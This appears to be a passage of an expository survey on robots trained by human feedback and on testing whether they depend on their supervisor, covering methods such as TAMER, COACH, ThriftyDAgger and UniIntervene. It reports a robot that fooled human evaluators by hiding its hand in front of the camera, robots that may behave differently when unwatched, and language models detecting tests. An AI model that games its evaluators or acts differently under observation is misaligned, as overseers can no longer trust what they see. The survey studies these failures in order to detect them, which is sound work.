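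Those 19 people had been teaching a program that responded only to immediate approval, and they might have taught another kind of learner differently. In a second experiment, 42 people each trained a simulated robot to find its way through a small maze, and the discount factor applied during the training itself. Success again fell as the discount factor rose. The teachers adapted, and at 0.99 and above most gave more blame than praise, but the feedback of 35 of the 42 still contained at least one positive circuit. Each discount factor had only seven to ten teachers, but the difference between the extremes, 0 and 1, was large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

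### What a short-sighted learner loses

TAMER avoids the loop because it compares only the predicted feedback for the next step. This is +1 for going forward and −0.5 for going back, so the robot goes forward every time until it reaches the door. In this example, the robot can also give some weight to later feedback and still reach the door, as long as the discount factor is below about 0.82. Knox and Stone were the first to note that earlier projects using human approval tended to use unusually low discount factors, such as 0.7 and 0.75.

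The drawback is that the person has to teach every step. TAMER learns which actions a person approves of, but not what the actions are for. If someone blocks the usual route to the door, nothing the robot has learned will lead it to look for another.

Knox and Stone made a high discount factor workable by moving the robot back to the start when it reached the goal and continuing the learning as if the episode had not ended. In the door example, driving to the door repeatedly then earns 1 at almost every step, which is worth about 100, compared with 25.4 for the loop. With this change, the success rate in the maze was roughly the same for all discount factors below 1.

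They then put an obstacle in the maze, two squares before the goal. Nine of the 19 robots that had learned the route with a discount factor of 0.99 found a way round it, but none of those trained with a factor below 0.9 did. The robots that gave more weight to later rewards had apparently learned something about where the goal was, as well as which way to turn.

This success depended on the maze having only 30 squares, which let the computer update the value of every square about 40 times per step. In larger tasks, most algorithms mainly update the values of situations near the robot. When Knox and Stone imitated this in the same maze, the robots took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 before. Their explanation is that praise had raised the value of visited squares, while unvisited ones still had their initial value of zero, so the robots kept returning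 to familiar places.

Another way to avoid positive circuits is to make all feedback negative, much as *ROVE* subtracts 1 for every step. Knox and Stone rejected this for human teachers because it gives the robot a reason to end the task by any means, including failure. A robot that loses a point for every step can lose fewer points by driving down the stairs and ending the task early.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

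TAMER also assumes that a teacher gives the same feedback for a given action in a given situation throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that people don't do this. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided some green squares. After every step, the person moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats).

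In truth the dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. For two rounds, it either walked straight through the green squares, took an unnecessary detour around them, or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the feedback for the first step of that round:

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback for the same step |
|---|---|
| Through the green squares | 9.8 |
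| Detour | −18.3 |
| Best route | −10.8 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Earlier studies had also observed that teachers give less feedback as training goes on. This decline fits the same explanation, but MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the teachers may just have been tired.

### How praise can destroy a skill

Fading praise is harmful if the robot treats feedback as a fixed reward. Suppose TAMER updates its estimate after each piece of feedback f by

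R̂ ← R̂ + 0.2 (f − R̂)

Early in training, an enthusiastic teacher presses the key several times for the right action, and its estimate reaches 4. A worse action that once earned praise as an improvement has an estimate of 2. As the robot becomes reliable, the teacher gives the right action only a single press each time. After n such presses, its estimate is

1 + 3 × 0.8ⁿ

which drops below 2 at the fifth press. The robot then switches to the worse action, after a person has praised it five times in a row for the right one. If the teacher stops responding and the computer stores each silence as a 0, the switch comes after four steps. (A robot that records no penalty when nobody is watching makes the same mistake.)

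A robot trained in this way can keep its skill only if the teacher keeps praising it as generously as at the start. This is a direct form of supervisor dependence, because the robot gets worse when the teacher merely loses interest.

### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues propose to read feedback as a comparison with the robot's current behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the *advantage* of an action is

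A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the value of the action and V(s) is the average value of what the current policy would do. Suppose the dog's three routes are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the dog nearly always takes the worst, V is about 1, so the detour has an advantage of +1 and the best route +2. Once it nearly always takes the best, V is about 3. The detour now has an advantage of −1, and the best route has 0. Praise for the right action thus fades to nothing as the dog masters it, without the action having become any less good.

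Their algorithm, COACH, changes the policy's parameters θ after each action by

α f ∇ log π(a | s)

where α is the learning rate, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback always makes the action more likely, however weak the feedback is compared with last time. No feedback means no change, so the policy stays as it is when the teacher leaves. *MILE*, by contrast, treats a supervisor's silence as approval. If the feedback equals the advantage, the average update points in the direction that most increases the expected reward, and the policy settles at a local optimum.

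Real feedback only roughly matches this model. A dog that had always taken the detour should have got about 0 for taking it again, but people gave it −18.3. They had been told to teach the shortest route, and may have been punishing the dog's lack of progress. People also can't see the policy, so they have to guess it from what the robot does.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) addresses part of this weakness with a variant called E-COACH and proves that it converges when the feedback is the task's reward, a judgement of the policy, or the advantage. In a simulated grid, E-COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did badly with reward and had difficulty with advantage, although the paper notes that TAMER did well with advantage in other experiments.

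### COACH on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose a movement every 33 milliseconds, and a trainer used a game controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. The computer applied each signal to the robot's action about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing strength, to the actions before that. The strength halved about every half second for +1 and −1 but took nearly four minutes to halve for +4, so a single +4 could reinforce a whole sequence of behaviour.

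The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, such as following a pink ball or backing away when the ball came close. For one behaviour, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave a reward of +4 when it arrived. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. A team would want a behaviour to persist in the same way when it withdraws a supervisor.

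TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined several steps. It also tended to forget earlier lessons when it learned new ones, so the trainer had to repeat the feedback. The researchers then deliberately reproduced this forgetting. They rewarded the robot many times for staying still in front of the ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

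The demonstration confirms that unlearning can happen on a real robot, but it is weak evidence for comparing the two methods. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH worked. TAMER's failure with the lure was also predictable for another reason, since it had no way to reinforce a long sequence with one signal. However, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, reports that other studies found TAMER failing as tasks became more complex, and links its trouble with varying feedback to its short-sightedness.

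### Replacing the teacher with a learned reward

Both methods need a person to watch while the robot learns, which is impractical if learning takes hundreds of hours. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a network to stand in for the person. From time to time, a person compares two video clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The network learns a reward r̂ for every step so that

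P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over the two clips. If R₁ is greater than R₂ by 1, the person should prefer the first clip 73% of the time. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises r̂ while the comparisons continue.

Training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward across a set of simulated robot tasks. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

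Comparisons avoid some of the trouble with praise. Adding the same amount to r̂ at every step raises R₁ and R₂ equally when the clips have the same length, so a person's general tendency to praise doesn't affect the model. The person also has to pick the better clip however skilled the robot has become, so the signal shouldn't fade as praise can. But comparisons don't determine the overall level of r̂, and if attempts could end early, that level could decide whether finishing is worthwhile. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings because they gave away information about the task. This probably also prevented positive circuits, much like Knox and Stone's endless maze.

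When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The early clips had shown unskilled play, and the reward model had captured only part of what people wanted. The researchers conclude that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns. A learned reward reduces the supervisor's hours, but it is reliable only for the kinds of behaviour the supervisor has judged.

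### A hand in front of the camera

A reward model is also limited by what the person could see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera. The people comparing the clips thought the robot was holding the object.

The person judged a flat image, in which a hand grasping the object looked nearly the same as a hand hovering between the object and the camera. If people approve equally of both, training does not favour the real grasp, and hovering is probably much easier to find by trial and error. Unlike in the two-door problem, where the supervisor saw more than the robot did, the supervisor here saw too little, and the policy adapted to that one viewpoint.

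The post describes such policies as tricking the evaluators, but the robot only had to repeat movements that earned approval. The behaviour still depends on the supervisor in the sense used here, because it looks successful only to someone watching through that camera. Moving the camera to the side or asking the robot to lift the object would immediately expose the failure.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. It could keep the same policy and learning method because the fault lay in what people could see. The post gives no figure for how often the false grasp occurred. The remedy was specific to this task, and another task may need a second camera or a force reading that shows whether the fingers are holding anything.

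### Which problems remain

Many recent robots are trained without step-by-step praise. In the plug-inserting system of Luo, Xu and colleagues, an image classifier gives a reward only when the plug is in the socket. Moving back and forth in front of the socket earns nothing, so the robot can't build up reward by repeating a loop of actions. The criterion for reward also stays the same as the robot improves.

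The other two problems could still arise. The classifier relies on camera images, so a plug that looks seated but isn't could earn the reward. It also learns from images that people recorded before practice began, as did the reward model that led to the endless rallies in Pong. The policies in that study succeeded in all their test attempts, so there is no sign that they exploited either weakness. A team could reduce the risk by checking some rewarded attempts by hand and adding images of any false successes to the classifier's training data.

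When people still give step-by-step feedback, they seem to keep the same habits. *Can you see how I learn?* (Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments by Ho and others in which teachers used rewards to communicate what they thought of the learner's behaviour, even when this held back its learning. Their feedback again contained positive reward cycles.

For their own study of what people think a learner is doing, Hilpert and colleagues showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at various stages of training, one cleaning a room and one pushing a box of medication. The participants explained the learning in terms of the robot's goals, its knowledge, its decisions and the way it learned. In an earlier round of interviews with nine people, some inferred goals that the program didn't have, such as reaching the exit as safely as possible, though nothing in the reward concerned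 safety. None of these people were teaching, so the study can't show how such misreadings affect feedback. But COACH relies on teachers to judge each action against the robot's current policy, which they will do badly if they misunderstand that policy.

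## Withdrawing the supervisor and testing the robot alone

How well a robot performs without its supervisor depends partly on who decided when it got help during training and on how that help ended.

### Who decides when help comes

In most interactive training, the human decides when to take over. People are good at spotting trouble, but they have to watch the robot all the time, and nobody can watch ten robots closely at once. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) instead have the robot hand over control when its situation is novel or risky.

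To measure novelty, the computer checks how much several trained policies disagree, as Kelly and colleagues did to measure doubt. To measure risk, it trains a value function Q_G that estimates the robot's chance of reaching the goal by itself, with later success discounted:

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q_G(s, a)

The risk measure detects bottlenecks, such as placing an object on a crowded shelf, where the robot may fail even when the situation is familiar. The person chooses beforehand the share of steps on which to help, and the computer sets the thresholds to match. At 5%, the robot requests help when novelty or risk is higher than in 95% of the situations it has visited so far.

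Hoque and colleagues also put a price on help:

burden = number of interventions × (time lost in switching + length of each intervention)

Suppose each switch to the human and back adds as much work for the supervisor as 10 steps of steering. Six interventions of 5 steps then amount to 90 steps of work, while two of 15 amount to 50, though the person steers for 30 steps in both cases. ThriftyDAgger therefore leaves the person in control until the risk is well below the level that prompted the call. This saves labour but conflicts with HIL-SERL's advice to keep interventions short, so the schedule that requires the least work from the supervisor may not be the best one for making the robot independent.

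A fixed threshold can also keep a robot asking for help with things it has already learned. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example from simulated driving, in which the novelty measure triggered a request for help on a bend that the policy could already handle. The measure also failed to trigger a request when the car in front swerved and a human supervisor wanted to intervene.

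The AIM method starts with ordinary human interventions and trains a network to imitate the decision to step in. The network learns to score the person's actions as −1 and robot actions that differ clearly from the person's in the same situation as +1. The robot asks for help when its next action scores above a threshold. As its policy comes to match the person's behaviour, fewer of its actions exceed the threshold, so it asks less often without needing a preset schedule. In simulated driving and grid games, AIM did 40% better than ThriftyDAgger on takeover cost and learning efficiency. However, because the score measures agreement with the person rather than success, a robot would stop asking for help once it had copied a person's bad habit, but might keep asking after it had found a better way to do the task.

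*ARMADA*, tested on real robots, has the robot detect its own failures and call a human. Over two rounds of retraining, its intervention rate fell more than twice as far as that of Sirius, which dropped by 8.8 percentage points. However, ARMADA's rate was higher to begin with, so it could fall further.

### Replacing the supervisor with software

In several systems from 2026, software makes the decision and provides most of the help. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSERL, which needs a single recorded demonstration. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the relevant stretch of the demonstrated path, the software steers it back to within 5 mm, unless that would mean going backwards. If the robot gets stuck near the object for 20 steps, the software moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.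 Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, all help stops for the rest of training.

With every intervention mechanism disabled, the finished policies succeeded in all 50 attempts on each of six tasks, such as inserting a plug and hanging a spoon on a hook. On five of the tasks, training took no longer than with HIL-SERL. The policy for inserting the plug took 54 steps, compared with 99 in the demonstration, so it wasn't just retracing the recording. These results are good evidence that the automatic help left no lasting dependence. But people labelled the rewards by hand during training, so the robots still had human supervisors judging their work.

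Liu, Yu and colleagues also left the help on throughout training on a drawer-opening task. Success peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined. They suggest that the policy came to rely on external corrections, or that the software misclassified small movements as being stuck and interrupted too often. Only the first explanation involves dependence, and results from one task can't distinguish the two. Constant help is not always harmful, though. When they varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 cm and again kept the help on until the end of training, the policy still did better alone than one trained without interventions.

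UniIntervene, by Deng and colleagues, is the module that detects stalled progress. It estimates a value V for each situation, which should rise from 0 to 1 over a successful attempt, and calculates a risk from the last eight changes in it:

R = (1 − V) × the sum of 0.9^i × (0.005 − ΔV_i)

ΔV_i is the change in value i steps ago. If the value has recently risen by more than 0.005 per step, R is negative and the policy stays in control. If the value is flat, as when a plug is caught on the rim, R is positive and the module takes over. The module searches a memory of past interventions for the most similar situation, retrieves a better situation that the robot reached later in that attempt, and steers towards it.

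Humans controlled 14.6% of the training steps with UniIntervene and 34.3% with HIL-SERL alone. The success rates were 88% and 81%, but each comes from only 100 attempts, so chance could explain the difference. Deng and colleagues don't say whether they switched the module off for these tests. If it was on, the 88% measures the policy and the module together.

In the successor, UniIntervene++, Deng and colleagues train a scheduler to divide control between the policy and two helpers. One helper steers the robot towards the path of a successful demonstration. The other is a program that estimates where the objects are and carries out the task with ready-made movements. The scheduler receives a small penalty whenever it uses a helper.

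A reliable helper could still end up doing all the work, leaving the policy no practice. The scheduler therefore has to withhold help from time to time for a set number of steps. The policy passes this "probe" if it finishes the task, or if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. The scheduler lengthens the next unassisted stretch after several passes in a row, and shortens it after a large deviation or a safety failure. A policy that had found a good route of its own might fail a probe if it strayed too far from the demonstrated path before finishing the task.

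The comparison covers five real tasks, with 60 test attempts per task:

| Method | Average success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

AutoSERL did much worse here than in its developers' tests. In one attempt the gripper closed on nothing, and AutoSERL steered the arm back to the demonstrated path without reopening the gripper.

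UniIntervene++ almost eliminated human control but didn't reduce the total help. Helpers and humans together controlled 56.0% of the training steps, slightly more than the human did with HIL-SERL. The task program now provided most of what a supervisor would have contributed, and when Deng and colleagues removed it, success fell to 0% on both tasks they tried.

It matters more whether the policy can succeed without the helpers. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control grew from 35.8% to 90.5% during training, and its success rate in separate tests rose from zero to 88.3%. On that task, at least, the machine took over the supervisor's work during training, and the policy then learned to work without the machine. The unassisted stretches may have contributed to this, but every version with a scheduler used them, so their separate effect is unknown.

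*OopsieRecover* permanently replaces the supervisor's help with a program. It builds the program from five to eight human corrections per task, and the program steers the policy away from repeating the same mistakes. On real robots, average task progress was 61.0%, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The policy never changes, so the robot still needs the program and would make the old mistakes again without it.

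### Whether the supervisor's time pays off

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, ask whether each second of an operator's attention pays off after the operator releases the pedal. They trained an arm with a 16-joint hand on five tasks, including picking up a Lego piece and pulling open a drawer. During training, the operator took over by pressing a foot pedal. During the tests the pedal was disabled, and the operator could only make an emergency stop. Adding up their results over all five tasks gives:

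| Training | Successes in 130 attempts |
|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 70 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning without takeovers | 95 |
| The same, plus human takeovers | 93 |
| The same, plus a model that predicts takeovers (WHIRL) | 122 |

Adding takeovers changed the result by no more than one success on any task. The total number of trials is small, so a true benefit of up to about 9 percentage points remains possible. That would still be far smaller than the benefit of corrections with HIL-SERL, where two of three tasks went badly without them.

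The operators' behaviour may explain the difference. Yin and colleagues' operator took over only when the arm was about to leave its workspace or the hand had dropped or was losing the object, and returned control as soon as the danger had passed. These takeovers protected the equipment but showed the robot little about how to do the task. The operators in the HIL-SERL experiments showed the robot how to recover from problems and often how to finish the task.

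WHIRL gets more out of the same takeovers by learning to predict them. For each action, its model estimates the reward r̂, the probability d̂ that the attempt will end, the probability p̂ that the operator will take over at the next step, and its own uncertainty u. Training pushes the policy towards actions with a high value of

r̂ − d̂ − 0.4p̂ − u

This method also penalises interventions, but Yin and colleagues keep p̂ out of the critic, so the penalty doesn't spread back to all the steps that led up to a takeover. A robot that has to cross an area where people often interrupt it therefore has less reason to avoid that area altogether. The prediction still reflects one person's habits, and they warn that it may need recalibration for a much more or less cautious operator.

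The increase from 93 to 122 successes is large, but it can't all be attributed to predicting takeovers, because the model also improved the critic. When the researchers removed only the takeover term, the robot kept needing help for longer on both tasks tested. They don't report autonomous success rates for those policies. Each result also comes from a single training run and one operator, who knew which method was in use.

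### Ways of withdrawing help

A human supervisor can help less by making each intervention shorter, by intervening less often, or by staying out of whole attempts. In the plug example, these have different effects. Suppose the supervisor now only straightens the crooked plug, which works 95% of the time, and the robot pushes it in, which works 80% of the time. The sloppy grasp then succeeds in

0.95 × 0.80 = 76%

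of supervised attempts, which is still better than the careful grasp's 70%. Shorter interventions give the robot practice at pushing, but it still never finds out what happens if the plug stays crooked.

Intervening less often can reveal whether the robot depends on its supervisor, but a supervisor who chooses which mistakes to leave uncorrected will probably choose the mild ones. Randomly selecting whole attempts beforehand to run without intervention avoids this bias, and those attempts also measure the robot's autonomous success rate as training goes on. However, nobody prevents expensive mistakes during these attempts, and the robot may learn to behave differently in supervised and unsupervised attempts if it can tell them apart.

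No study described here compares all three while keeping the total amount of help the same. The nearest results each change something else as well:

- In HACO's driving experiments, the drop in success came when the person intervened less often but for longer each time, so the two changes worked in opposite directions.
- AutoSERL's comparison of help that stops with help that continues covers one task, and frequent false alarms could explain the result.
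- With UniIntervene++, a fixed mix of policy and helpers reached 75% and 80% on two tasks, compared with 88.3% and 85% for the trained scheduler. The scheduler reduced the help over time, but it also chose more sensibly between the helpers.

For now, the case for unassisted attempts rests more on the reasoning about credit than on direct comparisons.

Physical support is easier to fade, because it can shrink smoothly. In *FootQuery* (2026), a humanoid learns to climb stairs while virtual springs hold up its pelvis. If withdrawal starts from a limit of 70 newtons, the limit then follows

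70 × (1 − p)^1.5

where p goes from 0 to 1 over 168,000 training steps. Halfway through, the springs can supply at most 25 newtons, and at p = 0.9 only about 2. The limit then stays at exactly zero. Training also penalises the robot for using the support, and all tests take place without it. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a robot arm plays the human teacher's part by holding a real humanoid upright. It descends by 2 cm over 50,000 steps, until it carries almost none of the weight.

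Even very little support can matter, because a light touch at the right moment may prevent a fall. One correct action by the supervisor can do the same under DAgger, even as the supervisor's share of control shrinks. A final period of practice with no support would show whether the robot still relies on that help.

A supervisor can also influence a robot after leaving, through the stored data. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) examines a simulated delivery robot after one of its users leaves. At first, the robot took that user's preferred gap 66 percentage points more often than a robot that the user had never corrected. After further rounds of training with other people, the difference fell to 10 points if the old corrections stayed in the training data, and to 1 point if the researchers deleted them. Deletion worked less well when people's corrections only partly overrode the robot, because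 the other users' corrections then contained some of the robot's own movement, including its habit of taking that gap. Deleting everything a supervisor contributed would also discard useful lessons, so it makes most sense when the team has already identified a habit to remove.

### Robots that are meant to ask for help

ThriftyDAgger's robot can also ask for help after training. With this help, it succeeded in every test of a simulated peg-insertion task and a real cable-routing task. This combined success rate of robot and human is the right one to report if the owner will always have someone on call, but a robot designed to rely on help creates work for the people who answer its requests.

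Suppose twelve robots each call twice an hour, and each call takes an operator two minutes. One operator is then busy for 48 minutes in every hour. This sounds manageable, but calls arrive at random and pile up. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is

(0.8 / (1 − 0.8)) × 2 minutes = 8 minutes

where 0.8 is the share of time the operator is busy. The real wait would be somewhat shorter, because a robot that is waiting doesn't make further calls. A second operator would cut the average wait to about 23 seconds. An arm can hold a plug for eight minutes, but a car can't stop on a motorway for that long, so the staffing has to suit how long the robot can wait safely.

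A person who answers a robot's call for help also has to understand a scene they haven't been watching. In a study by Hoque and colleagues, ten people each looked after three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. The ThriftyDAgger method improved the robots' performance by 80% and the people's performance on their own task by 58% compared with the next-best one, with fewer switches between the two. The study suggests that well-chosen calls leave people free to do other work, although most workplaces would involve longer shifts and real consequences.

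A fair test of a robot that calls for help should include slow and missing answers. If the testers leave a random tenth of the calls unanswered, they can see whether the robot needed the help and whether it waits safely, tries again or does damage. The owner needs to know the success rate and how many calls each success took.

### A test with three conditions

A supervisor can affect a finished policy by intervening or just by being present. The test below separates these effects. It is an illustration based on the definition of supervisor dependence, not an established protocol, and the numbers are invented.

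| Condition | What the supervisor does | Successes in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Able to intervene | Watches and takes over as during training | 48 |
| Present but passive | Sits in the same place with a hand on disconnected controls | 45 |
| Absent | Leaves the room | 38 |

The 6-percentage-point gap between the first two conditions measures how much the robot gains from being rescued. The 14-point gap between the second and third measures how it reacts to someone's presence, since nobody touches the controls in either.

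The policy must stop learning before the test begins, or it will change between attempts. The order of the conditions should be random, so that a worn gripper or changing daylight doesn't affect one condition more than the others. To keep the third condition safe, someone in another room can watch through a separate camera and press an emergency stop, and any attempt they stop counts as a failure. The passive supervisor should sit where they sat in training, because a robot that responds to a hand on the controller may ignore the same person standing by the door.

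A gap of 14 points looks convincing, but its 95% confidence interval is

0.14 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 50 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 50) = 0.14 ± 0.145

or roughly −0.5 to 28.5 points. The interval includes zero, so the result is compatible with no reaction to the supervisor as well as with a very large one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, the team would need about 110 attempts per condition. Equal scores wouldn't prove much either. If the robot succeeded 45 times in both conditions, a true gap of nearly 12 points in either direction would still be plausible.

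Starting each condition from the same 50 positions can make the test more sensitive. *Mulligan* (2026), a method for collecting robot data, compares policies in this way and applies an exact McNemar test, which uses only the positions where the two results differ. Suppose the robot fails alone from 7 positions where it succeeded with the supervisor present, and the opposite never happens. The probability of such a one-sided result by chance is

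2 × 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.016

so the reaction is probably real. But if it fails alone from 12 such positions and succeeds only when alone from 5 others, the totals are still 45 and 38, and the probability is 0.14. A paper that gives only the two totals hides this difference.

Success rates can also miss a reaction to the supervisor's absence. A robot that moves twice as fast when alone may still succeed just as often, so the team should record speed, contact force and the path of the arm in every attempt. These measurements may reveal a difference in fewer attempts than a count of successes would.

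Neither gap alone proves supervisor dependence. To meet the definition, the team would also have to run the same test on a second policy whose supervision differed in one respect, such as including some attempts without help, and repeat the passive condition with a bystander in the supervisor's chair.

Leaving the robot alone in a room may not be enough to test it without supervision if it is built on a language model, because such models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, as Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025. Evaluators could instead record the robot's attempts at a task during ordinary work and judge them later, which would give it fewer signs of a test.

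### What papers count as success

Published success rates often leave out part of this information, as with UniIntervene. Yin and colleagues are unusually clear that they disabled the pedal and counted drops, timeouts and departures from the workspace as failures. Their operator stayed on hand for emergencies, so the test corresponds to the present-but-passive condition.

Even when a paper's tests don't allow anyone to intervene, a person is usually in the room. *AutoEval* (2025) notes that in a conventional evaluation, a person stays throughout to supervise the robot, reset the scene after each attempt and score the result. Tests like these can rule out human help during an attempt, but they can't show whether the robot works properly only when someone is watching.

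Resets are also a form of help. A person who puts the plug back within reach after every attempt removes problems that the robot would face in use. Even a robot that succeeds in 95% of attempts will need a person once every 20 attempts on average if someone has to clear up after each failure. At one attempt per minute, that is once every 20 minutes.

The person who judges success can also affect the result. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to evaluating robot policies, includes an example report in which the evaluator took no part in the training and didn't know which of two policies was running. An attempt to put an energy bar on a tray succeeded if the bar ended up on the tray and the tray was on the table. The report states that collisions with other objects didn't count as failures. A supervisor might well have prevented those collisions during training, so such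 a criterion could miss the behaviour that changes when the supervisor leaves.

The evaluator in a three-condition test will know whether the supervisor is in the room, but somebody else can judge the attempts from video that shows only the robot and the objects. *AutoEval* automates the judging by training a classifier to recognise success. It also trains a policy to reset the scene, and safety checks call a human if necessary. This makes it practical to run hundreds of attempts in an empty room. The same classifier should score all three conditions, after a check that it makes no more mistakes when a person is in the picture. The results should list every call for a human.
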